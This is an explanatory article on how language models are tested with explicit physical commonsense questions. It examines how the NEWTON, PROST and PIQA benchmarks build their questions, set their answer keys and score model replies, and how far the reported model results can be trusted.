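# Testing language models on explicit physical commonsense questions in True/False and multiple-choice form

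## What is being tested when a model is asked directly about a physical property?

Physical commonsense is the everyday knowledge of how objects behave when people handle them. For example, a dropped plate breaks, a pillow gives under the hand, and a thumbtack pricks. People learn most of this by touching things. Since at least 2019, researchers have been testing how much of it a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word, can learn from text alone. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that can be used to score different models. Some benchmarks ask about a physical property directly, as in "Which object is the most sharp?"

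Direct questions about physical properties cover a small part of physical commonsense. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) say it includes the attributes of objects, their relative positions, simple laws such as gravity, and affordances. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) adds the ability to track an object that has gone out of sight.

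A physical attribute, as used here, is a property that becomes apparent when someone handles an object, such as brittleness, softness, stiffness or sharpness. An affordance is something the object allows a person to do with it. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, and Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, illustrate it with a knife, which affords cutting, as does anything else with a sharp, rigid edge. Attributes explain affordances. *CreativityBench* (2026) gives the example that sharpness enables cutting, and *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) makes the same link with size, since one thing must be smaller than another to fit inside it.

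The practical interest comes largely from robotics. Engineers have begun to use language models to plan robots' actions, and the plans fail when the model misjudges what can be done with an object. Song and colleagues list physically impossible actions among the common failures. A text-only assistant can do damage too. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning?* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) opens with a person who is turning a work table into a play area for children and asks whether to remove the scissors, the pizza, the cake or the banana. The model in the paper's illustration picks the cake instead of the scissors. A camera would not always help a robot, because stiffness and brittleness often do not show in a picture, and learning by experiment which glasses shatter would be expensive.

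### One fact, four questions

A thumbtack is sharper than a baseball glove. Both objects appear in a question from NEWTON, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Its question templates, which are sentences with blanks for the objects and the attribute, turn this fact into four kinds of question.

The shortest form of question is a True/False statement about a single object, such as "A thumbtack is sharp." The answer key is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, here "True". Someone has to decide how sharp an object must be to count as sharp, and the statement doesn't give that threshold. Nobody will dispute that a thumbtack is sharp, but people might disagree about a pencil.

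A comparison such as "A thumbtack is more sharp than a baseball glove" is still a True/False statement, but the model only has to rank the two objects by sharpness, without needing a cutoff for what counts as sharp.

One four-choice question in NEWTON is "Which object is the most sharp?", and the options are an antacid, a thumbtack, a dress suit and a baseball glove. A model can also answer a question in this form by elimination.

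The last form leaves the attribute out. In the play-table template, the speaker explains that children are going to play at a work table, then asks about the same four objects, "Which of antacid, thumbtack, dress suit, baseball glove should I remove?" The model has to infer that sharp things endanger children before it can look for the sharp object. The keyed answer is the thumbtack, but a careful parent would also put the antacid away, so this form brings in considerations beyond the attribute it was meant to test.

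A question is explicit if it names the attribute it tests, so the single-object statement, the comparison and the "most sharp" question are all explicit. The play-table question is implicit because a model can answer it only by using an attribute that the question does not name.

Explicit questions also come in two polarities. Positive wording uses "is", "more" or "most"; negative wording uses "is not", "less" or "least".

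| Form | Positive wording (key) | Negative wording (key) | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-object True/False | A thumbtack is sharp. (True) | A thumbtack is not sharp. (False) | 50% |
| Two-object True/False | A thumbtack is more sharp than a baseball glove. (True) | A thumbtack is less sharp than a baseball glove. (False) | 50% |
| Four-choice | Which object is the most sharp: antacid, thumbtack, dress suit, baseball glove? (thumbtack) | Which object is the least sharp: thumbtack, grater, scissors, baseball glove? (baseball glove) | 25% |
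| Implicit, four options | Which of antacid, thumbtack, dress suit, baseball glove should I remove from the play table? (thumbtack) | none | 25% |

Negative wording in a True/False statement reverses the correct answer. A multiple-choice question that asks which object is "least sharp" needs a different set of objects, with three sharp ones and one blunt one, because an antacid, a dress suit and a baseball glove are all blunt and none of them would be the single right answer.

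The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% for True/False statements and 25% for four-choice questions. A score of 60% is only a little above chance on True/False statements but far above it on four-choice questions. A model can also score at chance by always giving the same answer. If half the statements in a set are true, answering "True" every time scores 50%. This is one reason researchers check for answer bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the content.

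Anyone who knows about thumbtacks and baseball gloves will get every explicit version in the table right. If a model gets some right and others wrong, its score depends on the wording or form of the questions as well as on knowledge of the fact.

### The models

After its first round of training, a model continues text. Given a question about sharpness, it may well produce another question about sharpness, as an exam paper would. Instruction tuning is the further training that teaches it to reply. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, developers show the trained model pairs of an instruction and a desired reply, and adjust its weights (the numbers that make up the model, also called parameters) so that the reply becomes more probable given the instruction.

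Human writers or a stronger model can write the pairs, and using a model is much quicker. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technique, describes how developers have ChatGPT write the replies and train a smaller model to imitate them. Developers also don't have to retrain the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction made of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 0.4% as many numbers as the matrix itself.

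How much a model learns about the world from instruction tuning is in dispute. Han and colleagues cite Ghosh and colleagues (2024), who found that instruction tuning may add no knowledge and can even degrade it, and Wu and colleagues (2023), who found that it redirects the model's existing knowledge towards the task. If either is right, a tuned model may beat its untuned version on questions about sharpness just because it now replies to questions, without understanding sharpness any better.

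The other distinction is how much of the model researchers can access. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose complete weights, architecture and code for running it are available to anyone, so a researcher can compute the probability of every possible next word. A closed model takes in text and returns text, and the company does not share the computation in between. The paper's example is ChatGPT used in a browser.

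The studies of 2023 compared small tuned models with much larger closed ones because researchers had few options in between. They could download and run the small models and pay to query GPT-4. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI and much of the industry had kept their weights closed from GPT-3 onwards, and Meta released Llama 2 with downloadable weights only in July 2023. GPT-4 had come out that March and scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) puts that score near the level of human experts. Wang and colleagues tested Google's Flan-T5 in sizes from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, Dolly with 6.9 billion and Alpaca with 7 billion. They compared these with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they put at 154 billion, and GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed. The small and large models also differed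 in training data and tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

The gap between the two groups has since narrowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. The old comparisons are hard to repeat, however, because companies change and withdraw closed models. Michaelov and colleagues point out that results on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% between March and June 2023, when OpenAI updated both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

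### Two ways to read an answer

There are two common ways to find out how a model answers the thumbtack question, and they can give different results.

One is to compare probabilities. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. For a question x and a candidate answer y made of m tokens, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities:

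$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

For a question about sharpness, the researcher adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option, such as "antacid", "thumbtack", "dress suit" and "baseball glove", and takes the option with the highest total as the model's choice. The model doesn't generate any text, so it cannot ramble or refuse. But every extra token adds another negative number to the sum, so long answers tend to lose regardless of sharpness. The usual fix is to divide the sum by the answer's length. Another is to label the options with letters and compare only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls far simpler than scoring the whole answer. For a True/False statement, the researcher compares the probabilities of "True" and "False".

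The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then match the text against the key. This is closer to how people use these systems, but the replies are harder to score. Wang and colleagues print nine models' replies to the thumbtack question. GPT-4 wrote "b) thumbtack" and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "thumbtack". Two sizes of Flan-T5 gave "(b)", a third gave "b", and the smallest gave "(d)", the baseball glove. Dolly wrote a full sentence choosing the dress suit. A matching rule that accepts only the letter would mark GPT-3.5 Turbo wrong, and one that accepts only the word would fail three correct Flan-T5 models. Another item stated that a grater is more sharp than clothing. The key was "True", and Dolly repeated the statement. A human marker might take that as agreement, but a program searching for the word "True" would not find it.

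Researchers usually have to score closed models by their written replies because, as Biderman and colleagues note, many commercial interfaces do not expose the probabilities of answers. Some studies therefore score different models in different ways. For example, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, ranks answers by probability for open-weight models and uses written replies for closed ones. In such a design, part of any difference between open and closed models may come from the scoring method.

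A model's score can depend on how its answer is read. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the text that instruction-tuned models went on to write, and found that the first token was a very poor guide to the written answer. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested five ways of extracting an answer from four models, using questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language. Scoring the option labels worked best for three of the models, while the fourth, a tuned version of GPT-3.5, did slightly better when it wrote freely. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. These questions were not about objects, but if the pattern carries over, the choice of method affects scores most for the small tuned models of 2023.

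Biderman and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, the same easy school science questions in two formats. It scored 72.4% with one format and 26.5% with the other, which followed the style of the MMLU exam. The lower score is about what guessing would give with four options. The model could not follow the MMLU-style format, so a researcher who had used only that one would have concluded that it knew almost nothing.

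A model can also answer correctly without the physical knowledge being tested. English speakers call a clever person "sharp as a tack", so a model that has often seen "sharp" and "tack" together could choose the thumbtack without knowing that a point can prick a finger. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection to tests that name the object, because a model can recall that knives cut without considering the edge. They instead hid the object and let the model ask up to 20 yes/no questions about its material, shape and other properties before picking one of eight affordances. The best of the 15 models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 45.9% of games, and people did about 20 points better. The game also requires skill at asking questions, so the models' shortfall does not measure physical knowledge alone.

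A model that picks the thumbtack when asked about sharpness may know that thumbtacks are sharp, or it may only have learned to handle this kind of question.

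## How are the questions written, and who decides the right answers?

In NEWTON, "thumbtack" is the right answer to a question about sharpness because at least three people rated thumbtacks as sharp and at least three rated each of the other options as blunt. No one measured how sharp the objects were. A program combined the ratings into a question and its answer key, so a score on these questions is only as reliable as the ratings and the rule that combines them.

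### From a 3D model to a rating

Wang and colleagues wanted every question to be about a physical thing, so they began with four collections of 3D models: Objaverse, the YCB set (made for research on robot manipulation), Google's scanned objects and Amazon's Berkeley Objects. They matched each model's title to the nearest entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They then removed repeated, uncommon or abstract categories and things people cannot handle, which left about 700 household objects.

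The researchers chose eight attributes through pilot studies on 5% of the objects, in which they tried out question wordings and looked for a set of attributes that covered as much as possible without overlapping. At least four annotators then rated each object on each attribute using a three-point scale. Each annotator saw the object's name, ten pictures of such objects and a description of each of the three options. The table paraphrases the two ends of each scale.

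| Attribute | What the annotators judged | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | How sharp it is | No sharp edges or corners, cannot pierce | Designed to pierce |
| Softness | How fluffy or squishy it is | Hard | Mostly soft |
| Stiffness | How much continued weight it bears before it deforms or cracks | Very little | Easily more than 10 kg |
| Brittleness | How easily a sudden impact breaks it | Survives most drops and blows | Shatters easily |
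| Elasticity | Whether it recovers its form after a squeeze or a blow | Does not recover | Recovers almost perfectly |
| Malleability | Whether people can reshape it | Cannot | Can, into almost any form |
| Surface smoothness | How smooth its surface is | Mostly very rough or bumpy | Mostly smooth |
| Surface hardness | How well its surface resists scratches and bruises | Marks easily | Hard to mark |

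Some of these definitions differ slightly from ordinary usage. On the sharpness scale, a shard of broken glass doesn't get the top rating because nobody designed it to pierce. The stiffness question is partly about strength, since an object that holds a load until it cracks may be stiff, strong or both. The annotators saw these definitions, but a model answering an explicit question is given only the word "sharp" or "stiff", so it can use the word correctly and still give an answer that doesn't match the answer key.

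To remove doubtful ratings, the researchers then kept an object-attribute pair only if at least 75% of annotators chose the same rating and that rating was the lowest or highest on the scale. This left 2,800 of the 5,600 possible pairs (700 objects times eight attributes).

Three out of four is a fairly weak test. Suppose that four people picked one of the three ratings at random. The chance that at least three of them would agree on the same extreme is

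$$2\left[4\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3\tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4\right] = \tfrac{2}{9} \approx 22\%$$

Real annotators disagree even though they don't guess. If 60% of people would call an object sharp and the other 40% would choose the middle rating, a group of four would still put it in the "sharp" set 48% of the time.

The agreement figures suggest how common dissent was. Wang and colleagues report an average agreement of 84.4%, from 78.7% for stiffness to 90.5% for sharpness. If every pair had exactly four ratings, each surviving pair would show either 75% or 100% agreement, and an average of 84.4% would mean that the four people were unanimous on only about 38% of the pairs. For stiffness it would be about 15%. (Some pairs may have had more than four ratings, which would shift these numbers.)

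### From ratings to a "least" question

The six explicit templates are short. In the versions below, A to D stand for objects and X for an attribute.

- True/False: A is X. True/False: A is not X.
- True/False: A is more X than B. True/False: A is less X than B.
- Which object is the most X? Options: A, B, C, D.
- Which object is the least X? Options: A, B, C, D.

The program fills a template using a condition with three parts: an attribute, a polarity and a number that Wang and colleagues call padding. Polarity is the end of the attribute's scale that the right answer comes from, and padding is how many objects to add from the other end.

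This table uses invented ratings, from 1 (lowest sharpness) to 3 (highest), to show how the rule might produce a "least sharp" question.

| Object | Four ratings | Most popular rating | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbtack | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 (100%) | Kept as sharp |
| Grater | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3 (75%) | Kept as sharp |
| Scissors | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3 (75%) | Kept as sharp |
| Baseball glove | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 (100%) | Kept as blunt |
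| Pencil | 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2 (75%) | Dropped, because the rating is in the middle |
| Fork | 3, 2, 3, 2 | None (50% each) | Dropped, because the annotators split |

For the condition {sharpness, low, 3}, the program takes one object from the blunt set (the baseball glove) and three from the sharp set (the thumbtack, the grater and the scissors). It puts them into the template "Which object is the least sharp?", and the correct answer is the baseball glove. The pencil and the fork can never appear in a question about sharpness.

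All three wrong options are at the opposite end of the scale from the right one, so a model can find the least sharp object by sorting the objects into sharp and blunt, without ranking them. It could even ignore the word "least" and pick the object that differs from the other three in sharpness. Comparison statements work the same way with a padding of one, which gives one sharp object and one blunt object, so a model could get all of these questions right without knowing whether a razor is sharper than a grater.

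The researchers removed objects from the middle of the scale, so hardly any object falls near the cutoff that a True/False statement about a single object needs. This makes the answer key clearer, but it also leaves out the objects that a model with vague knowledge would be most likely to get wrong. These include common objects such as forks, which a kitchen robot would often encounter.

The program generated 160,000 questions from the 2,800 pairs, in three tracks. The researchers modelled the tracks on the levels of comprehension, application and analysis in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education. The first track asks the model the rating questions that the annotators answered. The explicit track uses the six templates above. The implicit track uses nine scenarios, such as packing a backpack, that don't name the attribute. The filter left more pairs for elasticity, sharpness, softness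 and malleability than for the other four attributes, so the researchers re-sampled the explicit track to cover all eight about equally.

The benchmark's 160,000 questions all come from 2,800 judgements about objects. Each pair appears in at least 57 questions on average, or more counting the pairs behind every option. The extra questions help show how a model responds to different wordings and arrangements, but they add much less evidence about how many physical facts it knows.

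### Ordered lists and hand-written tricks

The earlier benchmark *PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) also used templates, but it had far fewer objects and decided the answers differently. Its 14 templates cover ten concepts, including direction, mass, height and whether an object rolls or breaks. In one example, four objects, including a glass and a pillow, fall from a balcony, and the model must fill in which is most likely to break.

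For each of mass, height and circumference, the researchers chose six objects that are easy to put in order. The objects for mass, from lightest to heaviest, are a leaf, a coin, an egg, an apple, a brick and a microwave. Each question uses four of the six objects. There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 ways to choose and arrange four objects, and every arrangement appears once with each of two opposite wordings, such as "longest" and "shortest", which makes 720 questions per template.

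The total of 18,736 questions can be reconstructed from three groups. Two templates for each of the three attributes give 6 × 720 = 4,320 questions. For each of six affordances, the researchers listed five objects that have it and five that don't, and each question combines one object from one list with three from the other. Five choices for the single object, 60 ordered choices for the other three, four positions for the single object and two wordings give 2,400 questions per affordance, or 14,400 in all. The remaining 16 questions are about direction.

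Most of that number comes from putting the same options in a different order. Six objects yield only 15 different groups of four, so a typical attribute template has 30 different questions if the order of the options is ignored. Counted the same way, all of PROST has fewer than 1,000. The researchers repeated the questions deliberately, to measure how much a model's answer depends on the order of the options.

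PROST's mass, height and circumference questions require ranking, which NEWTON's never do. To find the lightest of a coin, an egg, an apple and a brick, a model must do more than label each one "heavy" or "light". But these questions are implicit. One mass template has four objects each hit a hockey puck at the same speed and asks which puck slides furthest, so a model may answer wrongly because it fails to connect weight with sliding. The affordance questions, which make up more than three-quarters of PROST, mostly name the property outright, as in asking which object is easiest to roll. Nine people checked the researchers' lists and agreed with every ordering and with 94.6% of the decisions about which objects have an affordance.

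For *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) paid people to write the questions instead of using templates. Each question has a goal, a solution that works and a "trick", a similar solution that fails. One goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the choice is between blowing into a trash bag and blowing into a tin can. In an early trial, the researchers asked writers only for tasks and tools, and the writers kept coming up with forks and hammers. So the researchers showed each writer a page from instructables.com, a site where people post instructions for making things, and asked for goals it brought to mind.

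In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words, as in a taco question where the filling goes either "into" or "onto" the hard shell. Other annotators checked the questions, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. They then ran a program called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and discards the questions whose right answer the classifiers can predict too easily from patterns in the text. More than 16,000 questions remained for training, with about 2,000 for development and 3,000 for the final test.

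| | NEWTON, explicit track | PROST | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Six templates | 14 templates | A person writes each question |
| Options | True/False or four objects | Four | Two solutions |
| Range of objects | About 700 | A few dozen | Whatever the writers thought of |
| Source of the key | Majority of at least four annotators per object and attribute | The researchers' lists, which nine people checked | The writer, with other annotators as a check |
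| Reported human accuracy | None | None | 94.9% |

NEWTON's questions are built from templates and sound less natural than hand-written ones. One statement reads "A waffle is more hard on the surface than baseball bat", and some object names appear in the printed prompts with an underscore, as in "dress_suit". A model might therefore get a question wrong because of the phrasing instead of the physics. Templates do have the advantage that their awkward wording affects right and wrong answers alike.

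Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used a language model to look for grammar mistakes in PIQA and found them in 34% of the wrong solutions but only 13% of the right ones. They also gave an open-weight model each pair of solutions without the goal the solutions were meant to achieve. Its accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 77.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that remaining accuracy may come from physical knowledge, since blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band is a strange thing to do whatever the goal. But a PIQA score also partly reflects a model's ability to tell which sentence looks odd.

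When Chizhov and colleagues removed the questions from the benchmarks they checked, accuracy fell to chance only on Winogrande, where the model decides which person or thing a sentence refers to. They attribute this to its one-word answers. NEWTON's options are similarly short, and the list "antacid, thumbtack, dress suit, baseball glove" gives little hint that the question asks for the sharpest. The options in NEWTON's four-choice questions therefore probably reveal much less about the right answer than PIQA's do, though Chizhov and colleagues did not test them.

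### Are the keys right?

Wang and colleagues print several explicit questions along with the models' replies, and most of the answer keys are clearly right. For example, flannel is more malleable than a baseball, and it is false that hand towels are less soft than kitchenware. The key is more debatable for "Brussel sprouts are less smooth than laxative", which is marked "True".

Under the construction rule, at least three-quarters of the annotators must have rated the surface of Brussels sprouts as mostly rough or bumpy, and at least three-quarters must have rated a laxative as mostly smooth. The annotators had ten pictures to go by. Because the laxative came from a collection of 3D models, some of its pictures may well have shown a box or a bottle, in which case people were rating packaging. A model is given only the word, and laxatives come as tablets, powders and syrups, so someone who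 thinks of a gritty powder could fairly answer "False".

*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, a 2024 study of two other tests, sorts faulty questions into four kinds: those where the question and an option don't fit together, those that are incoherent, those with no good answer, and those that are ambiguous because the reader has to assume something before choosing. The laxative question belongs to the last kind.

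Wang and colleagues also generated a set of questions to show how others could extend NEWTON, and some of its answer keys are stranger. The questions ask which of four objects should go at the bottom of a box. They are implicit, but the program builds them from the same ratings as the explicit ones. When the options are a cigarette, a nutcracker, a breechcloth and a bandanna, the key is the breechcloth. Most people would choose the nutcracker, and it's hard to see why the breechcloth would be a better choice than the bandanna, which is also a piece of cloth. In another question, the key is "chip" rather than garlic, chocolate mousse or a blueberry.

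The ambiguity of single nouns probably explains some of this. A nutcracker can be a steel tool or a painted wooden soldier, and a chip can be a slice of fried potato or a poker chip. Other options are broad categories, such as "snack_food", which includes marshmallows and pretzels, and "cleaning_implement", which includes sponges and brooms. A person who rates the softness of a cleaning implement has to decide which one to imagine, and may do so based on the pictures, which the model doesn't have.

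Faults of this sort are common in rule-based benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a hand inspection of suspicious questions from other benchmarks. The most frequent cause of a wrong label was that an answer satisfied the benchmark's construction rule without being the better answer. The breechcloth looks like an example of this. The audit also found mistakes that later benchmarks had copied from earlier ones, sometimes into many generated variants. NEWTON has a similar risk on a smaller scale, because a wrong rating affects every question that uses it. The nutcracker appears as a wrong option in a second packing question, and the laxative in two more.

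If 3% of the object ratings were wrong, about 11% of four-choice questions would contain at least one wrong rating, since 1 − 0.97⁴ is 0.115. Some of those questions would still be valid, but others would have two right answers or none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that crowdsourcing can introduce human error despite the filter, but they do not estimate how much remains.

Whether a rating is wrong also depends on what the answer key is supposed to record. NEWTON's key records the majority opinion of a few people, and its accuracy formula counts a reply as correct when it matches that opinion. This seems reasonable for softness, because there is no obvious instrument for measuring how soft a birthday cake is. Surface hardness can be measured, though, and people can be wrong about it. Many people would not guess that ordinary window glass is harder to scratch than mild steel, so a model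 that had learned this from a materials handbook might lose marks for it. Some benchmarks instead take their keys from measured masses and hardness values, which avoids the problem but limits the questions to properties that somebody has measured. PROST's list for mass is in between, because people know without measuring that a microwave is heavier than an egg, but a scale could settle any doubt.

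PIQA also has some doubtful answer keys. One goal is to set all the clocks in a house accurately. In one solution, somebody reads a solar clock and shouts the time to a helper who adjusts the clocks. In the other, the owner replaces the wind-up clocks with digital ones. The digital clocks are marked correct, but Bisk and colleagues give this as an example where both solutions may technically work and one is simply more convenient. They also found that some of a model's apparent mistakes on the development questions were in fact right but took a web search to verify. Researchers have since tried to repair such tests. Global PIQA, a multilingual successor, has far fewer grammar mistakes in its English questions, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares PIQA and three other commonsense tests with four revised versions to find out whether the repairs change which models score highest.

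### The missing human score

Wang and colleagues do not report how well people do on NEWTON's explicit questions. The abstract's figures of 84% for humans and about 50% for GPT-4 come only from the first track, where the model answers the same rating questions as the annotators. The 84% is the average share of annotators who agreed with the majority. It could hardly have been below 75%, because the researchers had already discarded every pair with less agreement than that.

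The 84.4% agreement figure can't be converted into an accuracy on explicit questions either. A person who agreed with each rating 84.4% of the time, independently, would agree with both ratings behind a comparison about 71% of the time, and with all four behind a four-choice question about 51% of the time. But that person's score would almost certainly be higher, because people who disagree by one step usually still get the comparison right. For example, someone who gives a grater the middle rating for sharpness instead of the top one will still say that a grater is sharper than a baseball glove. The published figures don't show how often people disagree by two steps or picture a different object altogether.

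PROST has the same gap. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call their questions trivial for humans, but the nine people who checked the lists judged the objects and did not answer the finished questions. The claim is plausible for the question about glasses and pillows on a balcony, but people may not find the puck question trivial because it requires some physics.

Only PIQA comes with a human score, 94.9%, which is probably too high for one person working alone. Bisk and colleagues took the majority vote of several annotators, all of whom had scored at least 90% on a qualifying test. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters. For example, three people who are each right 87% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, would reach about 95% by voting. The researchers had also removed the questions on which people disagreed. The score is therefore a good estimate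 of what a small, selected group can do together on questions that people mostly agree about.

A NEWTON score of 80% could therefore be well below what an ordinary person would get, or close to it. Testing a handful of people on a few hundred of the finished questions would have been enough to find out.

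## How did models score on NEWTON's explicit questions?

GPT-4 answered 73.9% of NEWTON's explicit questions correctly in 2023, the best result among the ten models Wang and colleagues tested. Flan-T5-XL, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, came second with 64.4%, ahead of the far larger GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Six of the ten models are versions of T5, a text model from Google. Four of these are sizes of Flan-T5. The other two are Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL, which had extra training on replies that GPT-4 wrote, and UnifiedQA, which had extra training on question-answering datasets. Alpaca builds on Meta's LLaMA, and Dolly builds on an open model called Pythia. The last two models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

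Accuracy is the share of replies that match the answer key. The formula has no separate category for uninterpretable replies, so they apparently count as wrong.

| Model | True/False (%) | Four-choice (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.6 | 78.7 | 73.9 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 62.9 | 66.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.8 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL | 56.2 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| UnifiedQA-V2-T5-Large | 52.7 | 54.8 | 53.7 |
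| Flan-T5-Large | 40.1 | 54.9 | 47.1 |
| Alpaca-LoRA-7B | 65.2 | 26.4 | 46.8 |
| Flan-T5-Small | 51.2 | 24.2 | 38.4 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 34.5 | 35.8 | 35.1 |
| Dolly-V2-7B | 3.0 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| *Guessing* | *50* | *25* | *about 38* |

The combined column is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of questions of each type. The figures imply that about 53% of the questions were True/False, so the chance level for the whole track is about 38%. Flan-T5-Small scored almost exactly that, and its scores give no evidence that it knew anything about the objects.

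The ten models averaged 49.5% accuracy on the True/False questions, no better than guessing. Leaving out Dolly raises the average only to 54.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models show proficiency in both formats, which fits the top few models but not the True/False average.

### Scores below guessing

Dolly got 3.0% of the True/False statements right, probably because most of its replies could not be matched to either answer. To be wrong that often while always answering True or False, it would have had to distinguish true statements from false ones and then give the opposite answer.

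The replies that Wang and colleagues print support this. When asked whether ginger is less soft than a birthday cake, Dolly wrote several paragraphs about adulthood and what makes a person soft. When asked whether a waffle has a harder surface than a baseball bat, it wrote that the question was tricky, discussed ridges and valleys, and gave no answer.

Some of Dolly's other replies give a verdict and then contradict it. Dolly called the statement that hand towels are less soft than kitchenware false, which matched the answer key, but then explained that plates, bowls, cups and mugs are softer than hand towels. It also rejected the statement that Brussels sprouts are less smooth than a laxative, saying that sprouts are "more dense and less smooth". In both cases a human marker would have to decide whether to score the verdict or the explanation.

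The accuracy formula doesn't define what counts as a match, but the scoring program probably accepted little more than a bare answer. Four of Dolly's seven printed True/False replies contain the word "false". If the program had searched for that word, it would have marked Dolly right on many of the statements whose key was "False", and Dolly would have scored well above its actual 3.0%. This evidence is weak because it rests on seven replies that the researchers picked as examples.

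Dolly's scores of 3.0% on True/False statements and 11.9% on four-choice questions don't measure its physical knowledge, because they are consistent with both guessing and knowing a good deal about objects. If Dolly was only guessing whenever it gave a usable answer, about 6% of its True/False replies and about 48% of its four-choice replies were usable. But it could also have known more and expressed it in prose instead of usable answers. The scores do show that Dolly would be unsuitable for a program that expects a one-word answer.

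Wang and colleagues attribute most failures to hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or irrelevant. They adapted the prompt to each model family because an unsuitable prompt can understate a model's ability, but Dolly's scores suggest that the adaptation did not work for every family.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. For the statement that a grater is sharper than clothing, Flan-T5-Small output "(b) True", although (b) was the letter for "False". Flan-T5-Large output "no" for the same statement and "It's impossible to say" for another.

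### Does a larger model do better?

The four Flan-T5 models differ in size but share training data, so comparing them is the study's cleanest test of how size affects accuracy. On four-choice questions, accuracy rises with size, from 24.2% at 80 million parameters to 35.8% at 250 million, 54.9% at 780 million and 66.1% at 3 billion.

From the smallest size to the largest, Flan-T5 scored 51.2%, 34.5%, 40.1% and 62.9% on True/False statements. The two middle sizes, Base and Large, scored well below chance. It would be odd for a model to lose knowledge about objects when it grows from 80 million to 250 million parameters, so the form of their replies is a more likely cause. Of Flan-T5-Base's seven printed True/False replies, two run on into an explanation, such as "True: drill is a tool used to drill." Three of Flan-T5-Large's seven are neither "True" nor "False". If the scoring program gave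 no credit for replies like these, both models would score below 50% even if they were only guessing.

Model size explains less of the difference in scores between model families. GPT-3.5 Turbo is far larger than Flan-T5-XL but scored lower in both formats. More instruction tuning did not help at 3 billion parameters, where Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL matched Flan-T5-XL on four-choice questions and scored 6.7 points lower on True/False statements.

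### The first track and the "50% vs. 84%"

The abstract's 50% for GPT-4 and 84% for people both come from the first track, but they measure different things.

For this track Wang and colleagues use a measure they call agreement. It takes the share of replies that match the majority rating and multiplies it by the share of annotators who chose that rating:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{replies that match the majority}}{\text{all replies}} \times \frac{\text{annotators who chose the majority rating}}{\text{all annotators}}$$

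The human figure of 84.4% is only the second factor in the agreement measure. A model that matched the majority on every question would also score about 84%, so the abstract compares GPT-4's score with the highest possible score. GPT-4 matched the majority rating 57.1% of the time, which is a fairer figure to compare with 84.4%. If both sides are multiplied instead, an annotator who matched the majority 84.4% of the time would score roughly 71% on the agreement measure, against GPT-4's 50%. GPT-4 is behind in both comparisons, but by less than the abstract suggests.

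Even the 57.1% is hard to interpret. The filter kept only the lowest and highest ratings, so the middle option is never correct in this track, and a model that often picks it scores badly whatever it knows. NEWTON lists a tendency to choose the middle option among the models' common mistakes. GPT-4 matched only 10.3% of the stiffness ratings, well below the 33% expected from picking one of the three options at random, but it got 73.8% of the four-choice stiffness questions right.

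Conversely, some models may have scored well by giving the same answer every time. The correct answer is always either the lowest or the highest rating, so the accuracies of a model that always gave the lowest and a model that always gave the highest would add up to 100%. This pattern appears in the unscaled results.

| Attribute | One group of models | Another model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | 7.5% (five models) | 92.5% (GPT-4) | 100% |
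| Elasticity | 11.2% (three models) | 88.8% (Flan-T5-Base) | 100% |
| Malleability | 12.2% (Flan-T5-Large) | 87.8% (Flan-T5-Base) | 100% |

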